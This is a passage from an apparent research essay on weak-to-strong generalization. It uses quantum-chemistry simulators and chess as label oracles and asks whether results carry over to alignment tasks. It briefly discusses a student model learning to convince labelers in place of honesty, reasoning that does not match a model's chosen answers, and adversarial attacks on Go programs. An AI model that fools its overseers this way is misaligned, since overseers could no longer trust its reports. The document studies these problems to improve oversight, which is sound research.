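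Repeating the simulation with slightly different inputs shows how much input errors affect the result. If the height of the drop is uncertain by 10 centimeters, the computed fall time is uncertain by about 0.005 seconds. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small input errors grow until the forecast is useless, no matter how fine the grid is.

### Three ways to compute a molecule's energy

Quantum chemistry is a good test of simulators as oracles because chemists have several methods for the same problem and have compared them carefully. The input is the position and charge of each atomic nucleus. The Schrödinger equation then determines the energy of the electrons, but the cost of solving it exactly grows exponentially with the size of the system, so chemists use approximations:

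- *Density functional theory* (DFT) is relatively cheap. It calculates the energy from the density of the electrons. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, so chemists choose among many approximate formulas, called functionals.
- *Coupled cluster* theory starts from a picture in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that move together. The usual version, CCSD(T), treats pairs in detail and estimates the effect of triples. Chemists call it the "gold standard".
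- *Diffusion Monte Carlo* samples possible arrangements of the electrons at random. To make this practical, it takes the places where the electrons' wave function equals zero from a cheaper calculation. If those places are wrong, so is the energy.

Many applications, such as drug design, need the *interaction energy*, which measures how strongly two molecules attract each other:

$$E_{\text{int}} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

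Here $E_{AB}$ is the energy of the pair, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the energies of the separate molecules. The interaction energy can be as little as a ten-thousandth of the total, so a small relative error in the total can cause a large relative error in the interaction energy. Chemists usually aim for an accuracy of 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol).

### When the two best methods disagree

In *Interactions between large molecules pose a puzzle for reference quantum mechanical methods*, Al-Hamdani, Nagy and colleagues (2021) compared CCSD(T) with diffusion Monte Carlo on 17 groups of molecules. They subtracted both methods' error bars from the difference and counted any remainder above 0.6 kcal/mol as a disagreement. The methods agreed on 14 groups, including all nine with 24 atoms or fewer. The table shows two of the agreements and all three disagreements, in kcal/mol. More negative numbers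 mean stronger attraction.

| Molecules | Atoms | CCSD(T) | Diffusion Monte Carlo | Gap beyond error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two benzenes, side by side but offset | 24 | −2.67 ± 0.07 | −2.38 ± 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Three phenylalanine residues | 87 | −25.4 ± 0.2 | −26.5 ± 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Two coronenes | 72 | −20.6 ± 0.6 | −18.1 ± 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Circumcoronene and a DNA base pair | 101 | −28.7 ± 1.0 | −24.2 ± 1.3 | 2.2 |
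| Buckyball inside a carbon ring | 132 | −41.7 ± 1.7 | −31.1 ± 1.4 | 7.6 |

Coronene and circumcoronene are flat molecules made of 7 and 19 fused carbon rings. At room temperature, an error of 7.6 kcal/mol changes the predicted ratio of bound to unbound molecules at given concentrations by a factor of more than 300,000. The calculations were also extensive, using about 1.7 million processor-core hours in total.

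Al-Hamdani and colleagues also tested two DFT methods, which take less computation than either oracle and differ in their corrections for long-range attraction. One closely matched diffusion Monte Carlo and the other matched CCSD(T), so a researcher with only one set of reference values would have judged whichever method matched it to be more accurate.

Later work has found errors in both references. Schäfer, Irmler and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in noncovalent interaction energies from wavefunction theories for large molecules*, attribute the disagreement to CCSD(T). Its estimate for triple excitations leaves out a term that weakens the attraction, and the omission matters most in large molecules whose electrons shift easily. Including the term changed the result for two coronenes from −21.1 to −19.3 kcal/mol, close to the Monte Carlo value. For the buckyball, they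 could only estimate the correction, which reduced the gap beyond the error bars to 2.1 kcal/mol.

In *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems*, Fishman, Martin and Boese (2026) attribute only about a third of the coronene gap to CCSD(T). When they estimated the effect of treating triples fully and including groups of four electrons, their CCSD(T) value of −20.7 kcal/mol became −19.9, compared with −18.1 from diffusion Monte Carlo. Treating triples fully but leaving out groups of four gave −18.9. The modified method of Schäfer and colleagues also stops at triples, so part of its agreement with Monte Carlo may come from leaving out groups of four, which Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge could matter. The newer estimate includes more of the physics, but Fishman and colleagues had to carry over the correction from pairs of a similar molecule because the full calculation for coronene required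 too much computation.

The evidence against diffusion Monte Carlo is stronger for small molecules held together by hydrogen bonds. For a pair of acetic acid molecules, its result differed from that of coupled cluster theory by about 0.8 kcal/mol. In *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested the approximations in both methods one by one. None of the coupled cluster approximations could explain the gap. When the researchers improved the estimate of where the wave function is zero, the Monte Carlo result moved from −20.13 to −19.65 kcal/mol, within its error bar of the comparable coupled cluster value of −19.52 kcal/mol.

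Diffusion Monte Carlo overestimated the attraction between acetic acid molecules but probably underestimates it between coronene molecules, so a researcher can't correct its labels by adding a constant.

These comparisons are more informative than agreement between two Go engines trained by self-play, because CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo rely on very different approximations. But agreement within wide error bars can hide a consistent difference. When Schäfer and colleagues recalculated the nine small pairs more precisely, CCSD(T) gave an attraction about 0.3 kcal/mol stronger on average than diffusion Monte Carlo did.

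Greater numerical detail can also make a result worse. Chemists build the wave function from a finite *basis set* of simpler functions, which plays much the same role as a grid. Adding functions that spread far from the nuclei normally improves accuracy. But for a pair of coronene molecules, Fishman and colleagues found that many of the added functions nearly duplicated one another, so the software discarded some. It discarded more for the pair than for the two separate molecules combined, which distorted the energy difference between the pair and the separate molecules.

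### Errors in the cheap labels

Machine learning in chemistry depends on large datasets with DFT labels. Researchers use these datasets to train *machine-learned potentials*, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) checked the force labels in several widely used datasets.

Their first check needs no reference values. If nothing outside a molecule acts on it, the forces on its atoms must add up to zero. If they don't, some of the labels are wrong. Like the consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, this check can miss errors, because errors on different atoms may cancel.

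For four datasets, they then recalculated 1,000 random arrangements of atoms with the same functional and basis set but stricter numerical settings. The table gives the root-mean-square difference from the original labels, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å). The middle column gives the share of each dataset with a net force of at most 1 meV/Å per atom.

| Dataset | Small net force | Force error |
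|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x (larger basis set) | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| Transition1x | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| AIMNet2 | 42.8% | 4.8 |
| SPICE | 98.6% | 1.7 |

A few outliers caused most of the error in Transition1x, and without them the figure was 4.0. In ANI-1x, the errors affected most of the data. The net forces were large only in the part computed with the larger basis set, which the dataset's makers had intended as the higher-quality part. Kuryla and colleagues traced the net forces in the first three datasets to a shortcut that sped up the calculation in older versions of the software. In the SPICE sample, going from the tightest grid setting to the software's default changed the forces by 30.1 meV/Å, almost entirely because of one molecule.

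All these figures exclude the functional's error, because the labels were recalculated with the same functional. They measure how far each dataset's labels are from what its own equations predict.

The best general-purpose potentials have force errors of about 10 meV/Å, so label errors of 30 can hide real progress. If the errors of the model and the labels are independent, their squares add:

$$\text{measured error}^2 = \text{true error}^2 + \text{label error}^2$$

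With ANI-1x's label error of 33.2, a model with a true error of 20 has a measured error of 38.8, and a model with a true error of 10 has a measured error of 34.7. Halving the true error lowers the measured error by only 11%.

Such errors also affect PGR, depending on the error measure. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model have true errors of 30, 20 and 10. PGR is 0.5 when calculated from these numbers and 0.59 when calculated from the measured errors. With squared errors, it is 0.625 in both cases, because the label errors add the same amount to every score and the subtractions in PGR cancel it. Mean squared error is therefore safer when labels are noisy, provided the noise is independent of the models' errors.

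### Cheap labels for training, expensive ones for scoring

Two simulations of the same system, one using less compute than the other, provide a natural weak-to-strong test. The low-compute simulation is the weak supervisor, and a network trained on its results is the student. The high-compute simulation is the label oracle, and a copy of the network trained on its results sets the ceiling for the student's performance. A researcher can also weaken the supervisor in small steps by making its grid coarser.

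Koehler and Thuerey came close to this design. They trained networks only on the output of a coarse solver, then compared both the networks and the solver with a more accurate reference. They measured whether the networks were more accurate than the solver, but did not measure how much of the gap between the solver and a ceiling model the networks closed.

Their mathematical analysis of heat flow shows how a student can win. Suppose the temperatures around a metal ring form a wave, which flattens as the heat spreads. The student has a very simple rule: move each temperature some fixed fraction of the way toward the average of its two neighbors. It learns that fraction from the coarse solver's treatment of a single wave, which repeats every four grid points. The solver halves the wave's height in one time step, so the student learns to move each temperature halfway. For one choice of step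 length, their formulas give these heights after one step:

| Wave repeats every | Correct height | Coarse solver | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| 4 points (training) | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 0.7% | 33% | 0% |

On the training wave, the student reproduces the solver's error exactly. On the two-point wave it is almost right, although it was never trained on a correct label. On the eight-point wave its error is about three times the solver's. The student's form happens to suit short waves, and a trainer without the correct heights could not tell where the student stops being more accurate than the solver.

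Koehler and Thuerey found similar effects in neural networks. Nearly all the network designs they tested became more accurate than the solver after several time steps on an equation for a wave moving at constant speed. None did on the first step, which they had been trained to imitate. With unfamiliar starting waves, only a convolutional network, which works on small neighborhoods, matched the simple rule's success. In another experiment, a network was trained on the first two snapshots from a solver that stopped its calculations too early. The snapshots contained only smooth waves, but for a while the network predicted the later movement of shock waves better than the solver did.

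The chess models in *Transcendence* beat their teachers because averaging removed mistakes that different players didn't share. A solver makes the same mistake every time, so averaging can't help. Koehler and Thuerey's student networks improved on their solver only where their own structure kept them from reproducing its mistake. This result depends on the equation, the solver and the network, and Koehler and Thuerey present it as conditional. They also cite work by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned the errors in their simulated training data.

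Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied when a student's structure guarantees an improvement. They call the student's mean squared disagreement with its supervisor the *misfit*, and proved that under certain conditions

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The student chooses the available function closest to the supervisor's labels. If the available functions include the correct one and every blend of any two of them, the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the remaining distance between the student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. This would be valuable for oversight, since a trainer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers.

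Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets of molecular properties, such as how well a substance dissolves. Each student was MolBERT, a network pretrained on a large collection of molecules. The supervisors were much smaller networks with far less training, so the labels didn't come from a low-compute simulation. The students' gains closely followed the misfit, but the exact guarantee failed in the results they list for one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. With the largest supervisor, the formula allows an error of at most 0.90, and the student's error was 1.07. All eight students exceeded their limit, by 0.04 to 0.17. A second theorem allows for this by adding one term for limited data and another for students that can't represent the truth exactly, but a trainer without an oracle can't tell how large the second term is.

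Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the analysis to classification, again under conditions on the student. Misfit alone can be misleading. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger students disagreed more with their supervisors without finding many more correct moves. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) adds that training on biased weak labels generally doesn't lead to the correct function, even with unlimited data.

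Chemists often combine labels that take little compute with labels that take much more, but they do it to get an accurate model with less compute, not to study supervision. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) examines a common method, which trains a network on many low-compute labels and then fine-tunes it on a few high-compute ones. Other methods learn the difference between the two kinds of label, or learn both kinds at once. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports no clear evidence that any of these methods is consistently best.

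*Upscaling DFT-trained machine-learning interatomic potential toward Quantum Monte Carlo accuracy* (Hložný, Brndiar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a potential trained on DFT labels for a one-layer sheet of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms, then retrains only its output layers on a fairly small set of quantum Monte Carlo energies and adjusted DFT forces. The retrained potential comes close to quantum Monte Carlo accuracy, including in tests outside its training domain.

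This work doesn't test weak-to-strong generalization, because its students see some of the oracle's labels. Withholding those labels would make it such a test, but the results probably wouldn't be encouraging. A network trained from scratch on DFT has no other source of information about molecules, so it will tend to learn the functional's systematic errors. A student that had already learned from laboratory measurements would be more like the language models in the chess experiments, which already knew some chess. Even with such a student, the oracle could bias PGR, because a ceiling model trained on CCSD(T) could learn its exaggerated attraction between large molecules.

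### Language models and simulated physics

Simulators can also produce large numbers of questions for language models. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a program that generates scenes with pulleys, springs, collisions and rotating objects, and takes the answers from the simulation. Models that did well on these questions also tended to do well on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically). This is good evidence that the generated questions are useful for comparing models, but much weaker evidence that each label is right, because a test can rank models well even if many of its labels are wrong.

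Comparisons with people are less common. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (February 2026) summarizes earlier tests of language models and vision-language models. In those tests, strong verbal reasoning generally did not lead to reliable physical prediction, and the models rarely came close to human performance. The summary predates the newest models.

*PhysCodeBench* (2026) tests whether models can write a simulation, instead of predicting its result. The best model without special training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.9 out of 100 and passed 23.8% of the physical tests. That model came out in 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do now. A group of cooperating agents scored about 67 after training for the task. The more lasting finding is that checking whether a program runs is not enough to grade it. Of Claude's programs that ran and should have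 kept momentum or energy constant, about two thirds did not.

A model that can write and run a simulation can use it to answer the prediction questions, so an experiment on physical intuition has to block access to code, just as an experiment on chess has to block access to a chess engine.

### Checking simulators against experiment

Only measurements can show whether a simulator's equations describe the world. Diffusion Monte Carlo has a good record of matching measurements. Al-Hamdani and colleagues cite its accurate predictions of how strongly two layers of graphene stick together, and how strongly molecules bind in several forms of ice and in crystals of carbon dioxide, ammonia and benzene.

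Experiments have not settled the dispute over large molecules. Lambie and colleagues explain that the calculations describe two rigid molecules in a vacuum at absolute zero, while a laboratory measurement includes the effects of temperature and any solvent. Removing those effects introduces errors that are hard to quantify. For some similar large complexes, the reported uncertainty of the experimental energies reached a few kcal/mol, too much to decide between −20.6 and −18.1.

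A method that has worked on small systems may not work on larger ones. The interaction energy is about 10 times as large for the buckyball in its ring as for a pair of medium-sized molecules, but the disagreement between the two reference methods is about 76 times as large. Schäfer and colleagues argue that CCSD(T) is so accurate for very small molecules partly because two of its errors cancel: it overestimates the effect of triple excitations and omits quadruple excitations. In large molecules whose electrons shift easily, the overestimate becomes too large for the omission to offset.

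The falling ball shows the same problem. The simulator with no air resistance and coarse time steps gives the right answer for a drop of 20 meters, 2.07 seconds, because its two errors cancel. For a drop of 80 meters it gives 4.09 seconds, but the real ball takes 4.46. The time steps still add about 0.05 seconds, while the error from leaving out air resistance grows with the height of the drop.

A researcher who needs reliable labels for large molecules could keep only those on which CCSD(T) and diffusion Monte Carlo agree. That would have removed three of the eight largest groups in Al-Hamdani and colleagues' comparison, including the buckyball. The researcher could also keep every molecule and score the method against each reference separately. If the method beats its supervisor on both scores, that result holds whichever reference is right, but it could still be wrong if the two share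 an error.

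## Whether results from games and solvers carry over to alignment tasks

Chess, Go and SAT are *rule-closed domains*, meaning that written rules determine every correct answer. Most tasks that worry alignment researchers lack such rules, such as judging whether a long program does what its user wanted or whether a model's report on its own work is honest.

The most direct way to test whether results carry over is to run the same methods on both kinds of task, and Burns and colleagues came close to this in 2023. Their first two kinds of task were chess puzzles and 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions about ethics, science, common sense and other subjects. The third was *reward modeling*, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. It is the closest of the three to real alignment work because developers use such predictions as the training signal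 in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### The same methods in three settings

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain training | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From near 0 to over 40% | About 10%, almost never over 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly level |
| Bootstrapping | Small gains | Clear gains | No gain |
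| Confidence loss | Median PGR rises from about 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap | Not reported | Not reported |
| Extra training on the task's text | Not reported | Not reported | PGR rises by about 10 to 20 points |

The extra training in the last row taught the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies before it saw any weak labels. The ceiling model got the same training, so a general improvement in the student doesn't fully explain the gain in PGR.

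In all three settings, students nearly always beat their supervisors, and larger students agreed with their supervisors less often. But a developer also needs to know which method to choose and how much of the gap it will close, and the chess results alone would have been misleading on both. Plain training recovered less of the gap as students grew in chess, but not on the language tasks. Bootstrapping helped in chess but made no difference on reward modeling.

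The subject may not explain all of this, because the training differed too. Students went through the language data twice, the chess data five times and the reward data once. Only the language students stopped early, when their agreement with held-out weak labels peaked, which added about 5 points of PGR. The chess labels were single moves, while the other labels were probabilities. These differences probably can't explain the opposite trends with student size, but they make the results harder to compare than they appear in the table.

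Easy-to-hard generalization also differed between the two domains where Burns and colleagues tested it, language tasks and chess. Large models trained only on easy language items often did well on the full test. Models trained only on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they had seen, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. However, Burns and colleagues measured difficulty by human failure rates in chess and by the size of model needed to get an item right in the language tasks.

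### The confidence loss

A student that trains on weak labels is rewarded for copying its supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss works against this by also training the student toward its own current answers. On a yes-or-no task, let $f_w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $\hat f$ the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains toward

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f$$

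For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% but the student leans toward "yes", the target starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 = 0.825. The student first learns the task from its supervisor, and then its own answer counts for more than the supervisor's.

The method adjusts its rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This step suits these datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them in advance, but they consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes choosing a chess move. "Is this code safe?" has only two answers, but a trainer would have to estimate what share of the code is safe, probably from the same flawed labels. The step made little difference on most datasets, so a version of the method without it might work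 more widely.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried the loss on open models, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising a Llama model of 8 billion. It beat plain training on 16 of 21 language datasets. If the loss made no difference, it would win at least 16 times only about 1.3% of the time. However, a test that takes the size of each gain into account gave a much weaker result (p = 0.135), so the losses were probably larger than the typical win. None of the group's other modifications helped consistently either. Burns and colleagues had seen the big improvements only at much larger gaps between supervisor and student, so the size of the models may matter as much as the subject. (EleutherAI also writes that the loss didn't help in chess, but the original study reports no such test.)

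### Trust functions outside chess

*Trust Functions*, the 2026 study that filtered a weak teacher's chess moves, also covered multiple-choice knowledge questions and mathematics. The table uses the study's accuracies to compare two filters with random selection of the same number of weak labels. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the teacher-student pairs.

| Task | Pairs | Keeping labels the teacher is confident in | Keeping labels the trust function rates highly |
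|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 8 | +2.7 | +4.6 |
| Knowledge questions | 8 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 students | 4 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 student | 1 | −1.6 | +8.1 |

The chess results alone would have been enough to identify the best method. They would also have suggested that confidence filtering, which is much simpler, was worth doing, but it barely helped on the other tasks. Almost half of confidence filtering's total gain on chess came from a single student.

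Results also differed between model families. Unfiltered weak labels raised the Qwen3 students' mathematics scores by 7 to 9 points but lowered the Llama student's score by 2.8 points on a different set of problems.

Using a trained trust function on a new task is a harder test than training a new one for each task. *Trust Functions* measures how often a function rates a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. Functions trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, averaged 92% on five other multiple-choice datasets. A function trained on chess puzzles averaged 56% on the same five, so almost nothing carried over. The paper attributes the drop to the change of task format, but the subject also changed, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

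The 92% is probably inflated. The function scored nearly 100% on three of the datasets, OpenBookQA and two sets of school science questions from ARC. MMLU's standard training file includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, and it has about 100,000 questions, the same size reported in the study. If the researchers used that file, the function had probably trained on many of the same questions. The other two datasets are a better guide. The function scored 85% on SciQ, which also covers science, and 76% on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations. With a different teacher, it scored 78% and 69%. Social IQa is arguably the closest of the five to the judgments alignment requires, and it had the lowest score with both teachers.

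### What is unusual about rule-closed domains

These domains are unusual, which helps explain the mixed results. A typical chess puzzle has one move that counts as correct. In reward modeling, the "correct" reply is the one a labeler preferred, and another labeler might have preferred the other. A method that pushes students toward confident answers could therefore work well on puzzles but do harm where reasonable people differ. Reward modeling also scores students against human judgments, so a student that judged replies better than the labelers would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

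Chess players also agree on what winning means, so weak labels only have to show the student that its task is to find good moves. A label such as "this answer is honest" has to teach the student what honesty means as well. A student could fit many of the same labels by learning "this answer would convince the labeler", which differs from honesty when labelers are fooled. A chess student could similarly learn to predict the move a weak player would choose instead of the best move, but a researcher can usually use an engine to check which one it has learned.

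An oracle can label unlimited data, but more labels don't always help the student. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. If the supervisor's errors were purely random, though, they would tend to average out. A result from 50,000 puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to training on 500 examples from experts, which could work better or worse.

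Scoring is also quick, so researchers can try hundreds of variations and keep the best one. Wen and colleagues' AI agents did this, and one of their better methods didn't carry over to production training. When each score takes days of expert time, researchers can't tune a method that closely, so one that needs such tuning may fail.

The supervisors' errors also differ from human errors. A small language model's mistakes on chess puzzles have different causes from the mistakes in judgment a person makes when tired or flattered. Chess researchers could remove this difference fairly easily by using the moves of weak human players on Lichess as the weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar check for language tasks, using third graders to supervise the strongest models.

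### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup differs from supervising a superhuman model. They call the first *imitation saliency*. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what people think. If it is then trained on human labels, the easiest solution may be to predict the label a person would give, mistakes included, instead of the answer its own knowledge supports. The student models in the experiments had never been trained to predict small models' answers, so they were less likely to copy those models' mistakes.

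To test how much ease of imitation matters, the researchers added a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could simply copy the answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since a real student would have to predict the supervisor's answer rather than read it. But it shows that the confidence loss, which gave the best results on language tasks, can lose nearly all its benefit when copying is easy.

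A second experiment kept the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changed only the type of error. When the errors came from a simpler classifier that the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on its labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Anyone who imitates a weak supervisor by randomly corrupting an engine's labels will therefore get encouraging results that depend on that type of error.

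The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The students' pretraining data included human chess games and probably many examples of the language tasks, such as simple science questions with their answers. A superhuman model's pretraining data may contain no such examples of its best knowledge. Leakage might explain part of the gap between the language and chess results, since chess games record the moves people played, not necessarily the best ones, but nobody measured this.

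Leakage can't fully explain why students beat their supervisors. Burns and colleagues also had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for two newer vision models trained on images without category labels. PGR was 58% and 42%. Here the students had to apply knowledge that nobody had shown them how to use, although image recognition isn't a superhuman task either.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

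Researchers often treat domains with fixed rules as easy cases and reason that a method that fails there is unlikely to work on messier tasks. Tseng and colleagues apply this reasoning to the failed defenses of Go programs. They argue that Go should favor the defender because the programs play far better than people on average, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program needn't give up ordinary playing strength to become robust. If Go programs still can't be made robust, they conclude, robustness will likely be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

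We can illustrate when this argument works with invented numbers. Suppose 95% of the methods that would work on an alignment task also succeed in the game, as do 60% of the methods that wouldn't. If we initially give a method a 50% chance of working on the alignment task, success in the game raises that chance to 61% and failure lowers it to 11%, so failure is far more informative. Now suppose many good methods rely on something the game lacks, so only 50% of good methods succeed in it, compared with 40% of bad ones. Success then raises the chance to 56% and failure lowers it to 45%, so neither result is very informative.

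Weak-to-strong training on chess may well be closer to the second case, because it relies on what the student already knows, and many language models know little about chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. The trained models solved at most about 25% to 30% of the test puzzles, compared with 66.5% for models playing at a rating of 1800. When the researchers gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position, none got any right. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning has worked better in mathematics because models see much more mathematics than chess in pretraining.

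That failure also depended on how the models were trained. Hwang and colleagues had trained two of the models on 1,000 worked explanations before reinforcement learning, without success. Tang and colleagues, whose small chess model beat its teacher, used about 40,000 explanations, and the model's share of correct first moves rose from near zero to nearly half. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so their scores aren't comparable. Still, the later result shows that when one version of a method fails in a favorable domain, another version may work. Before concluding that a method is at fault, a researcher can check how well the student does without training and after training on correct labels.

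The results of Burns and colleagues give the argument mixed support. With the weakest supervisors, plain training recovered almost nothing on chess. It also recovered little on reward modeling, but it recovered more on the language tasks.

The Go failure is stronger evidence because the defenses didn't depend on knowledge of language. It is also a counterexample to the general claim that superhuman average performance brings robustness. The prediction that other systems will be even harder to defend is less certain. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, and language models learn from much more varied text. But attackers can send a language model almost any text, which gives them far more options than a Go board does.

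### Does training on checkable tasks improve other skills?

If practice on tasks with checkable answers improved reasoning in general, games and solvers could be useful for training as well as testing. The recent chess studies don't show that it does, because they mainly measure chess performance. Tang and colleagues think their approach is likely to work in other fields that have a strong specialized program, but repeating the training in each field wouldn't show that chess training improves other skills.

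Skills don't always carry over even within chess. A model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on chess positions outscored gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess benchmarks, but it played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. The researchers suspect this was because they had trained it mostly on positions from the middle and end of games, which left it weak in openings.

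They also found that after reinforcement learning, a model that had first learned to name the best move chose better moves than before, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Models that had first learned whole sequences of moves scored similarly, and their reasoning mostly matched their moves. Another language model judged whether the reasoning matched, so these results are less certain than the chess scores. An oracle that labels only the final answer can't detect a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, and training on its labels can make the mismatch worse.

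Any claim that chess training improves a model's mathematics or judgment would need a control group trained with random rewards, because the improvement might not come from the chess. *Trust Functions* discusses earlier findings that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that results carry over would be a correct prediction about a new domain, made before anyone runs the experiment. A researcher could rank four methods on chess and predict the same order on, say, medical advice. A random guess would get the whole order right one time in 24. Two correct predictions in unrelated domains would be strong evidence, especially if the differences between methods were larger than the noise.

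Predictions based on a measured condition may work better than predictions based on the domain. Bootstrapping helped clearly only in the setting where direct training recovered less as the gap grew, so it may help wherever direct training leaves a lot of the gap open. The unfiltered chains in *Trust Functions* provide a small test:

| Student | PGR with direct training | Gain from the chain |
|---|---|---|
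| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 3.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.95 | 1.0 points |

The chain helped most where direct training had left the most room for improvement. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because there were only three students and nobody predicted it in advance. But the pattern fits the results fairly well, whereas "bootstrapping helps in chess" would have been a poor basis for predicting them. The pattern could also apply outside chess.

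Dionisopoulos and colleagues similarly found, within one domain, that three measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted how well a model did afterwards. One was how often the moves it mentioned were legal. The team identified these relationships after seeing the results, and with only one base model, so the natural next step is to predict results for a different model or subject.

Researchers can also remove the special features of chess one at a time. They could cut the data to a few hundred items, use human moves as weak labels, or check the final score only once. If a method's advantage disappears when the data is reduced, it will probably disappear on expert-labeled tasks too. If the advantage remains after every change, it is more likely to carry over, although no version of chess can test whether the student understood a vague instruction.

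To check whether results carry over to alignment tasks, researchers need at least some labels on the real task that are better than ordinary human supervision. EleutherAI calls for such a "validation set" because its own results varied so much between datasets. About 350 items per method are enough to reliably distinguish a method that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, and fewer are often enough if both methods answer the same items.
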